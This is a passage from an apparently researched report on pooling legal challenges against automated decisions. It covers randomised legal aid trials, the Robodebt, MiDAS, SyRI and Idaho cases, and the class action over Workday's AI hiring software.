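The court gave judgment against 32% of the tenants offered lawyers and 52% of the others. Those offered lawyers were also less likely to default or fail to appear (16%, compared with 28%) and won more orders for repairs and reduced rent. According to the legal aid staff, the lawyers worked out how much rent tenants really owed and negotiated time to pay. They also pursued the welfare agency when it had paid too little or sent the money to the wrong landlord.

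Only 56% of the group offered lawyers got one, mainly because staff had first planned to give some tenants just advice or a paralegal's help. In the other group, 4% found a lawyer for themselves. If the 20-point difference in judgments came entirely from this 52-point gap in representation, having a lawyer reduced a tenant's risk of losing by about 38 points. This estimate may be too high, because some of the tenants without lawyers could have benefited from advice. The paper's abstract reports 22% against 51%, but that seems to compare tenants who had a lawyer with those who didn't, which loses the advantage of random assignment.

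Greiner and Pattanayak tested help from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students represent clients under supervision. The trial included 207 people with appeals over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. Some were appealing against the state's refusal to pay, while others were defending a decision to pay that their employer had appealed. Of those offered a student lawyer, 76% won, compared with 72% of those who were not. The difference could have been due to chance. The researchers' preferred estimate of the offer's effect ranged from a 6-point reduction in the chance of winning to a 9-point increase.

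The offer did cause a delay. Cases took an average of 53 days from the first interview to the decision, compared with 37 days without the offer. The students needed time to investigate and prepare, and often asked to postpone the hearing.

Two later trials involved people facing eviction in Massachusetts. Nearly all of them first had some help with their court forms or a meeting with a lawyer. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) followed 129 cases in a district court. About two-thirds of the people offered a lawyer for the whole case kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who had only the initial help.

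The companion trial, *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012), took place mostly in a specialist housing court and covered 184 cases. This time the comparison group could also use a "lawyer for the day", who helped them negotiate at the courthouse but did not argue in court. People offered full representation received an average of about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, and the comparison group an estimated 1.7. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in who kept their home, the money involved or any other important outcome, but with so few cases they could have detected only a large difference.

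### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that people in the comparison groups found help anyway. In the unemployment trial, about 39% of the comparison group probably did, while more than 90% of those offered a student lawyer had representation. Greiner and Pattanayak reject this explanation for their result, and a comparison with Seron and colleagues' trial of New York tenants supports them. The gap in representation was about 51 percentage points in the unemployment trial and 52 in the New York trial, yet only the New York tenants clearly benefited.

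Outside help does make it harder to measure the effect of having a lawyer, as opposed to being offered one. Greiner and Pattanayak's estimate of that effect ran from a 14-point reduction in the chance of winning to a 23-point increase, a range they called useless, so having a lawyer could still help moderately. The housing court trial has a different limitation, because its comparison group had a lawyer for the day by design. It therefore tested whether more help is better than some.

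The programmes also found their clients in different ways. In New York the paralegal approached people already in line at court, and the legal aid provider in the district court trial sought out suitable clients. In the unemployment trial, claimants had to telephone the Harvard office. Callers who were not offered help still won 65% of their appeals against a refusal, compared with 47% across Massachusetts. Greiner and Pattanayak suspected that the office was mostly reaching people who could manage without it. I think the most important lesson for a collective body is that a service that waits for complaints may miss the people it could help most.

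The type of hearing probably mattered as well. In unemployment appeals, the judge questioned the witnesses and may have made a special effort to help people without lawyers. In the housing court trial, only seven of the 137 cases that went to court had a hearing with evidence, and the parties settled nearly all the others. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, notes that a housing specialist often led the mediation forcefully and that the judge encouraged settlement, which may have left lawyers little room to change the result.

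An older trial with young people accused of offences fits this explanation. As Greiner and colleagues describe it, the offer of a lawyer made no visible difference in one court, where informal, judge-led procedures discouraged lawyers from asserting their clients' rights. In another court, the offer reduced findings of delinquency from 56% to 40%. Lawyers seem to help more when there is something to dispute and a procedure for disputing it.

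### When delay helps and when it hurts

Cases in New York also took longer when tenants were offered lawyers, about 111 days compared with 82 for the others. But tenants usually stay in their homes while the case continues, so the extra time can help even those who eventually lose. For a worker whose benefits the state has wrongly refused, a longer case means more weeks without money. About a third of the Harvard office's clients were in that position, and Greiner and Pattanayak concluded that, in purely financial terms, its clients as a whole might have been better off without the offer of help.

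If the state had already granted the benefits and the employer appealed, the worker kept receiving payments during the delay. So the effect of slower, more thorough help depends on what happens to the disputed money, home or account in the meantime. A platform user with a suspended account, like a worker denied benefits, goes without while waiting. A collective challenge that takes years would be worse for both, unless someone can get the decision put on hold first.

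Lawyers reduced the New York court's work after judgment. About 13% of cases in the group offered lawyers had further motions at that stage, compared with 29% of the others. Tenants without lawyers may have agreed to terms they could not keep and then had to return to court.

### From a trial to a whole city

New York later phased in free lawyers for tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* studied this change using court records from 2016 to 2019. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose possession of their homes, owed less under court judgments and faced fewer eviction warrants. This suggests that the benefits in Seron and colleagues' study were not limited to a small project with carefully chosen judges, although the later study was not a randomised trial.

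Giving lawyers to tenants across a whole city can also affect people who never go to court. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years of the programme starting. A trial with a few hundred tenants would miss this, because it is too small to change what landlords charge. Large-scale help with challenges to automated decisions could have similar side effects. A deployer might respond by making fewer mistakes, but it might also raise its prices or stop serving people it expects to complain.

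### Cheap help from AI tools

A chatbot can now draft an appeal in minutes at little or no cost. None of these trials tested one, and neither KFF's figures nor the Commission's show whether people used AI to appeal. It is therefore hard to say how much these tools improve people's chances, or how much work they create for the bodies that hear appeals.

There was no sign of a surge in Medicare Advantage appeals by 2024. Chatbots were already widely available, but the share of denials appealed was almost the same as in 2023. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the 2025 data would not show a surge because they omit the number of appeals.

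The Massachusetts eviction trials roughly show what help with drafting can achieve, because people in the comparison groups had help with their forms. In the district court, that help was a poor substitute for a lawyer. An AI tool that mainly produces documents is likely to be most useful when appeals are decided on paper and the original request lacked information, as KFF thinks may be true of some insurance denials. It would be less useful to someone who has to question a witness or respond to an offer in a courthouse corridor.

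A tool can also help many people while lowering the average success rate. Suppose a tool doubled the number of Medicare Advantage appeals from about 470,000 to 940,000 a year, and the additional appeals succeeded half as often as the existing ones. The overturn rate would fall from 81% to about 61%, but around 190,000 more appeals would succeed each year. Evaluations of these tools therefore need to report the number of successful appeals as well as the success rate.

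The extra work falls on whoever has to read the appeals. If a tribunal or ombudsman receives twice as many complaints with the same staff, people with good claims wait longer, and the unemployment trial shows how much even two weeks can matter. The tribunal or ombudsman could group similar complaints and decide the shared question once. Individual complaints that are easy to file could then form the basis of a collective challenge.

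### Where cheap help could replace pooling

Whether a person still needs a group depends largely on what else the deployer stands to lose. Suppose an AI tool makes each dollar that a claimant spends *k* times as effective as a dollar spent by the deployer. In the contest model each side still spends in proportion to its stake, so the claimant's chance of winning becomes

kV1 / (kV1 + V2).

If a dispute over $500 affects nobody else, both sides have $500 at stake and an equal chance of winning. A tool that makes the claimant's spending ten times as effective raises their chance to 91%. But in the earlier example of 10,000 people with $500 claims, where one defeat would cost the deployer $5 million, the same tool raises a lone claimant's chance from 0.01% to only 0.1%. The tool would have to make the claimant's spending 10,000 times as effective to give them an equal chance.

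The deployer can use AI too. KFF thinks such technology partly explains why insurers typically answer a standard request within about a day. If both sides' spending becomes ten times as effective, *k* returns to one and the odds are the same as before. The model leaves out the merits of the case, so it probably understates how often a clear and well-documented appeal succeeds. Still, it suggests that cheap help can largely replace pooling for isolated mistakes, such as a missing medical record, but can do much less when the dispute is about the system itself.

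An AI tool can explain a refusal, draft a request for records and find the right body to appeal to. But it cannot alert people who don't know that a system was used to assess them, make a deployer respond, supply other people's results for comparison or check that the deployer carries out a remedy.

### What the trials leave untested

No published trial appears to have randomly given people access to a class action, an ombudsman or a technical expert shared across cases. The legal aid trials come closest, but none involved a dispute about an automated system. The people in those trials already knew they had a problem, so the results do not show whether outside help would lead more people to notice one.

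The researchers measured results mainly from official records. Seron and colleagues could not tell whether tenants who lost actually had to leave, or whether landlords made the repairs they had promised. The researchers in these trials also did not examine whether the landlord, employer or public agency treated the next person differently, although changing that treatment is often the main purpose of a collective challenge.

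That would be difficult to test with the same design. If a class action forced a company to withdraw a faulty hiring system, applicants in the comparison group would benefit too, so a trial might find no difference between the groups. Researchers would instead have to compare whole areas, employers or agencies that have access to the collective body with others that don't. New York introduced free lawyers gradually, which made a comparison between areas possible. A city or regulator could also introduce a new complaints body gradually, and choose at random which areas get it first.

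## Court cases against governments

Most of the evidence on group lawsuits comes from individual cases. The six below are among the best known. In each, a government used an automated system to set people's benefits, rate their work or look for fraud, and a union, legal aid office, campaign group or law firm challenged it in court.

| System | Who pooled, and how | First lawsuit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
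| Idaho disability budgets | A civil liberties group ran a class action for about 4,000 people | 2012 | Ruling in 2016, settlement in 2017 |
| Arkansas home-care hours | A legal aid office represented several clients | 2016 | Ruling in 2018 |
| Houston teachers' scores | A union sued together with several teachers | 2014 | Ruling and settlement in 2017 |
| Michigan unemployment fraud | A union and a legal centre sued, and other lawyers brought a class action | 2015 | Settlements in 2017 and 2022 |
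| Dutch fraud-risk system (SyRI) | Campaign groups and a union sued in their own names | 2018 | Ruling in 2020 |
| Australian welfare debts (Robodebt) | A legal aid office ran test cases, and a law firm brought a class action | 2019 | Settlements approved in 2021 and 2026 |

### Secret formulas in Idaho, Arkansas and Houston

In 2011 many Idaho adults with developmental disabilities learned that Medicaid would pay for less of their care. The state set their budgets with a formula that it refused to disclose, calling it a trade secret. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued and obtained the formula, which was a spreadsheet. They found that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its past records because of errors and used the rest to predict what people would need. Their experts also found basic statistical flaws in the formula.

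In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that this way of setting budgets violated *due process*, the constitutional rule that a government must use a fair procedure before taking away something a person is entitled to. Few of the people affected could have paid for the expert work that supported the ruling.

Idaho agreed in 2017 to develop a new method in consultation with the people it covered. The state fell years behind, and in the early 2020s the two sides were still in court over the replacement. Earlier court orders protected class members from many of the cuts, which limited the harm from the delay. Still, the court could stop Idaho from using a bad formula much more easily than it could make the state develop a sound replacement.

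In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people could have, a decision nurses had previously made. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas heard from clients with similar cuts and took the state to court. The litigation exposed several mistakes in the software, and one of them, in how it handled cerebral palsy, affected hundreds of people.

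In 2018 a state judge sided with the lawyers and struck down the system because Arkansas had adopted it without properly telling the public and inviting comments, not because of these mistakes. The ruling left the state free to try again, and in 2019 it switched to a different assessment, under which some people lost their care altogether.

The Houston school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on students' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and during the lawsuit the teachers' expert got too little access to the code to reproduce the scores.

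In May 2017 a federal judge decided that the teachers had a strong enough due process claim to go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district had also acknowledged that correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The judge rejected the teachers' broader argument that it was irrational to use the scores at all. In the settlement that October, the district, which had already stopped using the software, promised not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify and paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal fees.

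### Fraud detection in Michigan and the Netherlands

Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Among other methods, it spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, which could make it look as if they had worked while claiming benefits. It then sent them questions, often through an online account they no longer checked, and treated silence as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute.

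The United Auto Workers union and the Sugar Law Center, a non-profit legal organisation, sued in 2015, and under a 2017 settlement Michigan agreed to review its fraud findings. It reviewed about 22,000 findings that the computer had made without human involvement and reversed 93% of them. The state reviewed these cases whether or not anyone had appealed, so this figure is much closer to a true error rate than the overturn rates for insurance or content moderation. The state refunded about $21 million.

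Getting compensation for the other harm took much longer. Lawyers filed a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015, but the two sides spent almost seven years arguing about whether the claims had been filed too late and whether people could sue the state for damages. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million after its supreme court ruled that people could sue.

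In the Netherlands, the government's SyRI system combined data from many public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government did not tell people when the system flagged them, so they had little chance of challenging it themselves. Campaign groups and a trade union could sue without finding someone the system had wrongly accused.

The Dutch government would not reveal SyRI's risk model because it feared that fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection, so the claimants had no technical analysis of it. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because no one could check how the system worked. The government stopped using it and did not appeal. Nobody received compensation. Parliament later passed a broader data-sharing law that opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI."

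As in Houston, the system's secrecy became an argument against it. This argument helps claimants who cannot get the records, but they still cannot show how many decisions were wrong, so the likely remedy is more openness or an end to the system.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme made an error similar to Michigan's on a much larger scale. Many Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 an automated system compared the earnings people had reported with income data from the tax office. The tax data covered longer periods, so the system divided the total evenly between the fortnights. If this average was higher than what a person had reported, the government sent them a letter asking them to explain the difference. If they did not provide enough information, it sent them a bill.

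Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and spends the other half on benefits. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. This person earns nothing while on benefits, so they are entitled to the full A$600.

The person's income for the year is A$13,000, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system therefore treats them as having earned A$500 in every fortnight they were on benefits, an income that would have reduced each payment by A$200. Over 13 fortnights, it calculates a debt of A$2,600, although the person owes nothing.

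Averaging only works for people with steady incomes, and few welfare recipients have them. According to government data reported in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, about 5% of people on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over a whole year. For youth payments, the share was less than 3%. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when their earnings differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

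The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the first settlement of the class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by taking their tax refunds or using debt collectors. People could challenge the calculation with payslips or bank statements, but these were often hard to find because the letters sometimes concerned work from several years earlier.

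The technical analysis was simpler than in the Idaho or Houston cases, and the difficulty was getting the government to stop. People could see without the source code that an annual average was a poor guide to fortnightly earnings, and that the law required the fortnightly figure.

### Tribunal rulings and test cases

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Murphy counted about 29 rulings up to May 2017 in which the tribunal rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The government did not change the scheme in response or appeal these rulings to a court, which could have decided the question for everyone.

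This is how Galanter expected a repeat player to behave. Losing 29 small cases mattered little to the government as long as it could keep collecting from everybody else. According to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, sought a Federal Court ruling on averaging. Its first client, Madeleine Masterton, challenged a debt in 2019. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), the department had legal advice that the scheme was probably unlawful, and it dropped her debt before the court could rule. The scheme itself continued.

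The same tactic was less effective against the service's next client, Deanna Amato. The government had already taken Amato's tax refund, so she still had a claim for interest after it gave the money back. On 27 November 2019, the government agreed to a court declaration that the debt was invalid. The same month, it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

These test cases were a form of pooling, even though each had only one claimant, because Masterton and Amato could use lawyers who had an interest in the rule as well as in the individual debt.

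### The first class settlement

Eight days before the Amato declaration, the law firm Gordon Legal filed an opt-out class action that eventually covered about 648,000 people. The firm worked on a no-win, no-fee basis and promised to pay the government's costs if the case failed. Murphy thought nobody could have brought the case otherwise.

The class wanted its money back with interest, and damages for distress. In February 2020 the government no longer defended averaging, but argued it could keep money it had collected from people who really had been overpaid. In May it announced it would refund everything it had collected on debts based on averaging, and it later cancelled the unpaid debts. By the time of the settlement, it had refunded A$707.9 million.

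The remaining dispute was largely about interest and damages. The two sides reached a deal on the first day of the trial, in November 2020, and Murphy approved it in June 2021. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including A$8.4 million for the cost of bringing the case. About 394,000 people were due to share the rest, or at most A$263 each on average. The payments went out in 2022, and people did not have to register.

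About 202,000 members received nothing but still gave up their right to sue over the same matters. Most had responded to a Robodebt letter by sending in their payslips or bank statements, which the government then used to calculate their debts. Murphy considered their claims weak, but let the 680 members who had objected to the settlement leave the class.

The class's lawyers had also alleged that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, a claim that could have led to much larger damages. The court initially refused to let them add it because it lacked sufficient detail, and accepted a revised version only in September 2020. Murphy saw little evidence that the ministers and officials actually knew, and suggested that a mistake was a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

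### How new evidence reopened the case

The government changed in 2022, and the new one set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. The commission made thousands of documents public, many of which had not come out in the class action. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* says this was because they were not relevant to the claims the lawyers had originally made. This is a common problem with discovery, since claimants may have to make a serious allegation before they can get the documents they need to support it.

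The documents suggested that officials had known of the legal problem from the start. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the second settlement, quoted the commission's finding that government lawyers had raised concerns about averaging in late 2014. A proposal sent to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

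In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to bring a claim for *misfeasance in public office*, which broadly means that an official knowingly or recklessly acted beyond their powers and knew, or did not care, that this would probably harm people. Omni Bridgeway, which funds lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, covered part of the cost.

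The government settled in July 2025, before the appeal hearing, and Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the payment scheme. This is on top of the refunds and the first settlement. A$35 million of the compensation goes to the funder, which had asked for A$71.25 million and is challenging the reduction (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

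Members can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for people who lost money to an averaged debt that the government could not later justify. Others who received such a debt can get A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. An individual assessment takes longer but can pay up to A$20,000 for distress and up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

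### Who gets paid, and when

Unlike the first settlement, this one pays only people who registered, and about 34% did. The others receive nothing more and, unless they left the class, can no longer sue. One objector warned that vulnerable people might not realise they had to register, because the first payments had come automatically. Beach accepted that some members probably struggled with official procedures, but thought the complexity of the new scheme justified the requirement. Any leftover compensation will go back to the government.

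About 125,000 people had registered when the court approved the settlement, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. If they shared all the money left after the deductions, they would receive an average of about A$3,500 each, more than 13 times the average from the first settlement. Most will probably receive less, because the judge expected a large majority to choose a fixed payment.

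When Beach approved the settlement, everyone was expected to have their money by the end of July 2028. That now looks too optimistic. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, Gordon Legal expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. The people with the most serious claims will therefore wait until about 13 years after the scheme began, and some will wait longer.

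The court has at least made it possible to monitor the process. Gordon Legal must report its progress and costs every quarter, and either side can return to court if there is a problem. Few individual claimants could monitor a government throughout such a process.

### What pooling contributed

Fraser and Stardust (2025) argue in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* that the threat of legal liability succeeded where tribunal decisions, news reports, a Senate inquiry and a Commonwealth Ombudsman report had not. The timing supports this, because the government resisted criticism for years and then abandoned its reliance on averaging in the month when the class action began and Amato won. But Victoria Legal Aid's test cases probably deserve at least as much credit as the class action, and the service describes its work as part of a broader campaign.

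The government promised refunds almost six months before it settled the class action, although Fraser and Stardust also present the A$751 million in refunds as a result of the settlement. The class action may have prompted the promise, since the lawyers were demanding exactly that money. But once the government had conceded that Amato's debt was invalid, it would have struggled to justify keeping other people's payments.

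The A$112 million is easier to attribute to pooling claims. Hardly anyone would have gone to the Federal Court alone for a few hundred dollars in interest. Because the class was so large, these small claims could support a case that cost A$8.4 million to bring.

Without the royal commission, the lawyers would not have had the evidence to reopen the case and win the A$475 million settlement, and without a change of government there might have been no royal commission. The new government probably also found it easier to settle because it could blame its opponents. Announcing the deal in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland attributed the harm to the "disastrous policies of the former Liberal government."

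But the royal commission could not order compensation. The class action could turn its findings into payments, and Beach accepted that no other funder was likely to have backed it. This seems to me the best argument for collective litigation from Robodebt. Several years after most individuals would have given up, an existing group with experienced lawyers could use evidence that someone else had uncovered.

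Neither settlement did much to protect people from future faulty systems. The government did not admit liability, and Fraser and Stardust note that the settlement orders created no binding law. Amato's case also ended by agreement. A future government that used averaging would probably lose in court, but no court has yet given a full judgment on what officials must check before they automate a decision.

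### The cases that did not become famous

People know about these six cases largely because the claimants won something, but similar efforts have failed. Florida teachers and their unions challenged a policy that rated some teachers on the results of students or subjects they did not teach. In *Cook v. Bennett* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the policy as rational, even though it was unfair to some teachers. Like the Houston teachers, they had union support, but they relied on the kind of argument that also failed in Houston.

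Fraser and Stardust found few significant Australian cases on automated decisions, and the results were mixed. In one, *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to cancel some of the interest on a tax debt. The court held that the letter did not count as a decision because no official had made one.

Collections of cases do not necessarily solve this problem. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes, chosen because they were well documented and had a high impact. A group that could not find a lawyer, or dropped its claim after the government refused to release the records, is unlikely to appear in such a sample. The six cases therefore show that collective litigation against a government can succeed, but not how often.

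These cases may also make newer systems look easier to challenge than they are. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and Idaho's formula fitted in a spreadsheet. A model that has learned from millions of examples would be much harder to analyse, although claimants could still object that nobody can check it. That objection is strongest against public bodies, because private companies generally do not have to meet the constitutional due process standard that helped the claimants in Idaho and Houston. People suing companies usually need a different legal basis.

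## Class actions against companies in the United States

In the United States, people who challenge a company's automated system mostly rely on laws about discrimination, contracts or consumer reports. Two of the best-known pending cases, against Workday over hiring and against UnitedHealth over medical care, began in 2023. By early December 2026, neither court had decided whether to certify a class.

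### The test for a class

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions for certification. The class must be too large for everyone to take part as a named party, and its members must share at least one question whose answer matters to all their claims. The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the rest, and they and their lawyers must be able to represent everyone fairly. If the class wants money, it must usually also show that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones, a condition called *predominance*, and that a class action is better than the alternatives. A class that wants only an injunction does not have to show predominance, but a single order must be able to help all its members.

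In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion. Wal-Mart had left most of these decisions to local managers, so the Court found no common reason why the women had lost out. By contrast, it said applicants could sue together if an employer gave them all the same biased test.

If a supplier of hiring software runs one model on every applicant, the model resembles the biased test. But if each employer chooses which features to switch on and how much weight to give the results, the supplier can argue that the software amounts to hundreds of different practices, much like the decisions of Wal-Mart's managers. To answer that argument, claimants need records of how each employer set up the software, and they need them before the judge decides whether to certify the class.

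Members must also show that the system harmed them. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit bureau's product that compared people's first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The product put a misleading alert in the files of all 8,185 class members, but TransUnion sent the alerts to businesses for only 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 could not recover damages, because an unsent alert had not concretely harmed them. Erin Kistler's suit against Eightfold involves the same consumer-reporting statute, so her class may have to prove both that Eightfold produced the scores and that employers received them.

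Age discrimination claims follow a different procedure, the *collective action*, which Congress borrowed from wage law. People are included only if they opt in, and those who stay out keep their right to sue but get no share of any award. The members must be "similarly situated", meaning alike in a way that helps to decide their claims, but common questions do not have to predominate.

Courts in California usually consider twice whether people can sue as a group. At the first stage, the judge looks mainly at what the plaintiffs allege, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, describes the bar as low. If the plaintiffs pass, the only consequence is that other people receive a notice inviting them to join. After discovery, the defendant can ask the judge to look at the evidence and break up the group (*decertification*).

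### Suing the software supplier

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected for all of them. He sued Workday in February 2023. Some rejections came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), in which the Dayton radio station BIN 1340 summarises reporting by Reuters. The plaintiffs take this speed as a sign that no person read the applications. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff, so that it learns to prefer similar people. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications.

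Employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was never Mobley's prospective employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains Mobley's argument that Workday can be liable as the employers' *agent*, meaning that it acted on their behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on that theory because Workday's customers had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, which left the claim of disparate impact.

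Lin also said that if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable as the employer's agent. A supplier's liability therefore depends on how much its software contributes to the decision beyond following the employer's instructions. At that stage of the case, Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. Workday still maintains that its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants.

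Under the agent theory, applicants could bring one lawsuit against the company that knows most about the software, instead of hundreds against employers. They would also have the shared control that claimants need against a common supplier.

Applicants can expect less help from the federal government than when the case began. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the commission relied on guidance about AI that it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private claimants can still use the theory, but they have to pay for the evidence.

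In June 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination laws do not protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. They cited a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million job offers.

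### The age collective

Lin had already allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action on 16 May 2025. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) defines this phrase as covering applicants whose applications were scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI, with a result other than a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically.

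Workday argued that there was no common policy to challenge, because employers can switch off or ignore the AI features, and the effect of any feature that learns from a company's staff would depend on who already works there. Judge Lin replied that the group's definition already left out people whose applications the AI never touched. She treated Workday's recommendation system itself as the common policy, and noted that in most large discrimination cases some branches of a company show a bigger disparity than others. If statistics can show a net effect across all employers, these differences need not break up the group.

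Workday also objected that some applicants were unqualified. Mobley's lawyers argued in *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Providing Notice of Collective Action* that qualifications were irrelevant to whether the members were similarly situated. Lin largely agreed, because people who want an injunction need only show that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply again. Someone who wants damages may have to show that they could have got the job. Lin suggested a trial in two parts, the first to decide the software's effect and any injunction for everyone, and the second to decide individual losses.

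This ruling is a limited victory. Lin had not examined any statistics on Workday's scores, and expressly left open whether the system works uniformly. It was also unclear where to draw the line between a recommendation and a refusal. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, rates how well an applicant's skills fit the job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A person rated "low" would probably belong in the collective, but Lin told the two sides to work out what to do about the ratings in between.

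The next problem was finding the members. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and that a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to join. Lin thought this estimate ignored the limits in the definition, and wrote that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

The judge first preferred to contact affected people directly. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), issued in August, required the plaintiffs to pay for advertisements on social media, and no notice appeared on the Workday platform. Applicants filled in an online form listing the employers they had applied to. An outside administrator then compared these employers with Workday's list of customers that had used its AI features. Applicants with a match could join,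 and the two sides would later ask the employers what the AI had concluded about each applicant.

Anyone who joined had to let these employers learn their name. That could put off people who are still looking for work, for much the same reason that French welfare recipients were afraid to ask about the algorithm that assessed them. The deadline for joining was 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. More than 15,000 people joined, which is a lot of plaintiffs but probably a small share of those eligible, about 1.5% even if only a million people were eligible.

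### Did the software score them?

In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify the wider classes. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report by Bot Mutiny, a website that covers disputes about AI, summarises Workday's arguments. Lin has not yet ruled on them.

Workday's main argument against the collective is that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. The administrator's check could not settle this, because it showed only that a person had applied to at least one employer that used the AI features, and the employer might not have used them for that job.

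The plaintiffs can cite Workday's 2025 acknowledgement that it hosts the applicants' data, can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up the Candidate Skills Match rating that an applicant received. Its contracts restrict access to personal data but make an exception for court orders. A missing score may therefore mean that the software never assessed someone, or that nobody has yet produced the record. This alone is not enough to save the collective, because Lin's August order requires the plaintiffs to show at the final stage that the AI had not recommended them.

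Workday also compares the employers mentioned in the plaintiffs' written statements. Of these, 112 had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants described the same rejections or silence from both groups. Workday says this suggests the software made no difference. But the plaintiffs' figures for 2024 imply about 13 applications for every job offer, so most applicants would be rejected or ignored whatever software the employer used. Individual stories can't show a moderate difference in rates between older and younger applicants, so they are equally weak evidence for both sides.

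The argument about the plaintiffs' expert is more serious. Workday says the expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained in discovery did not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused any disparity. Without some measure of age, nobody can tell whether older applicants received worse scores. Lin had expected graduation years or work histories to serve as substitutes, as they did in an earlier age case against Google. If the plaintiffs have that information and can match it to scores, they may still be able to make the comparison.

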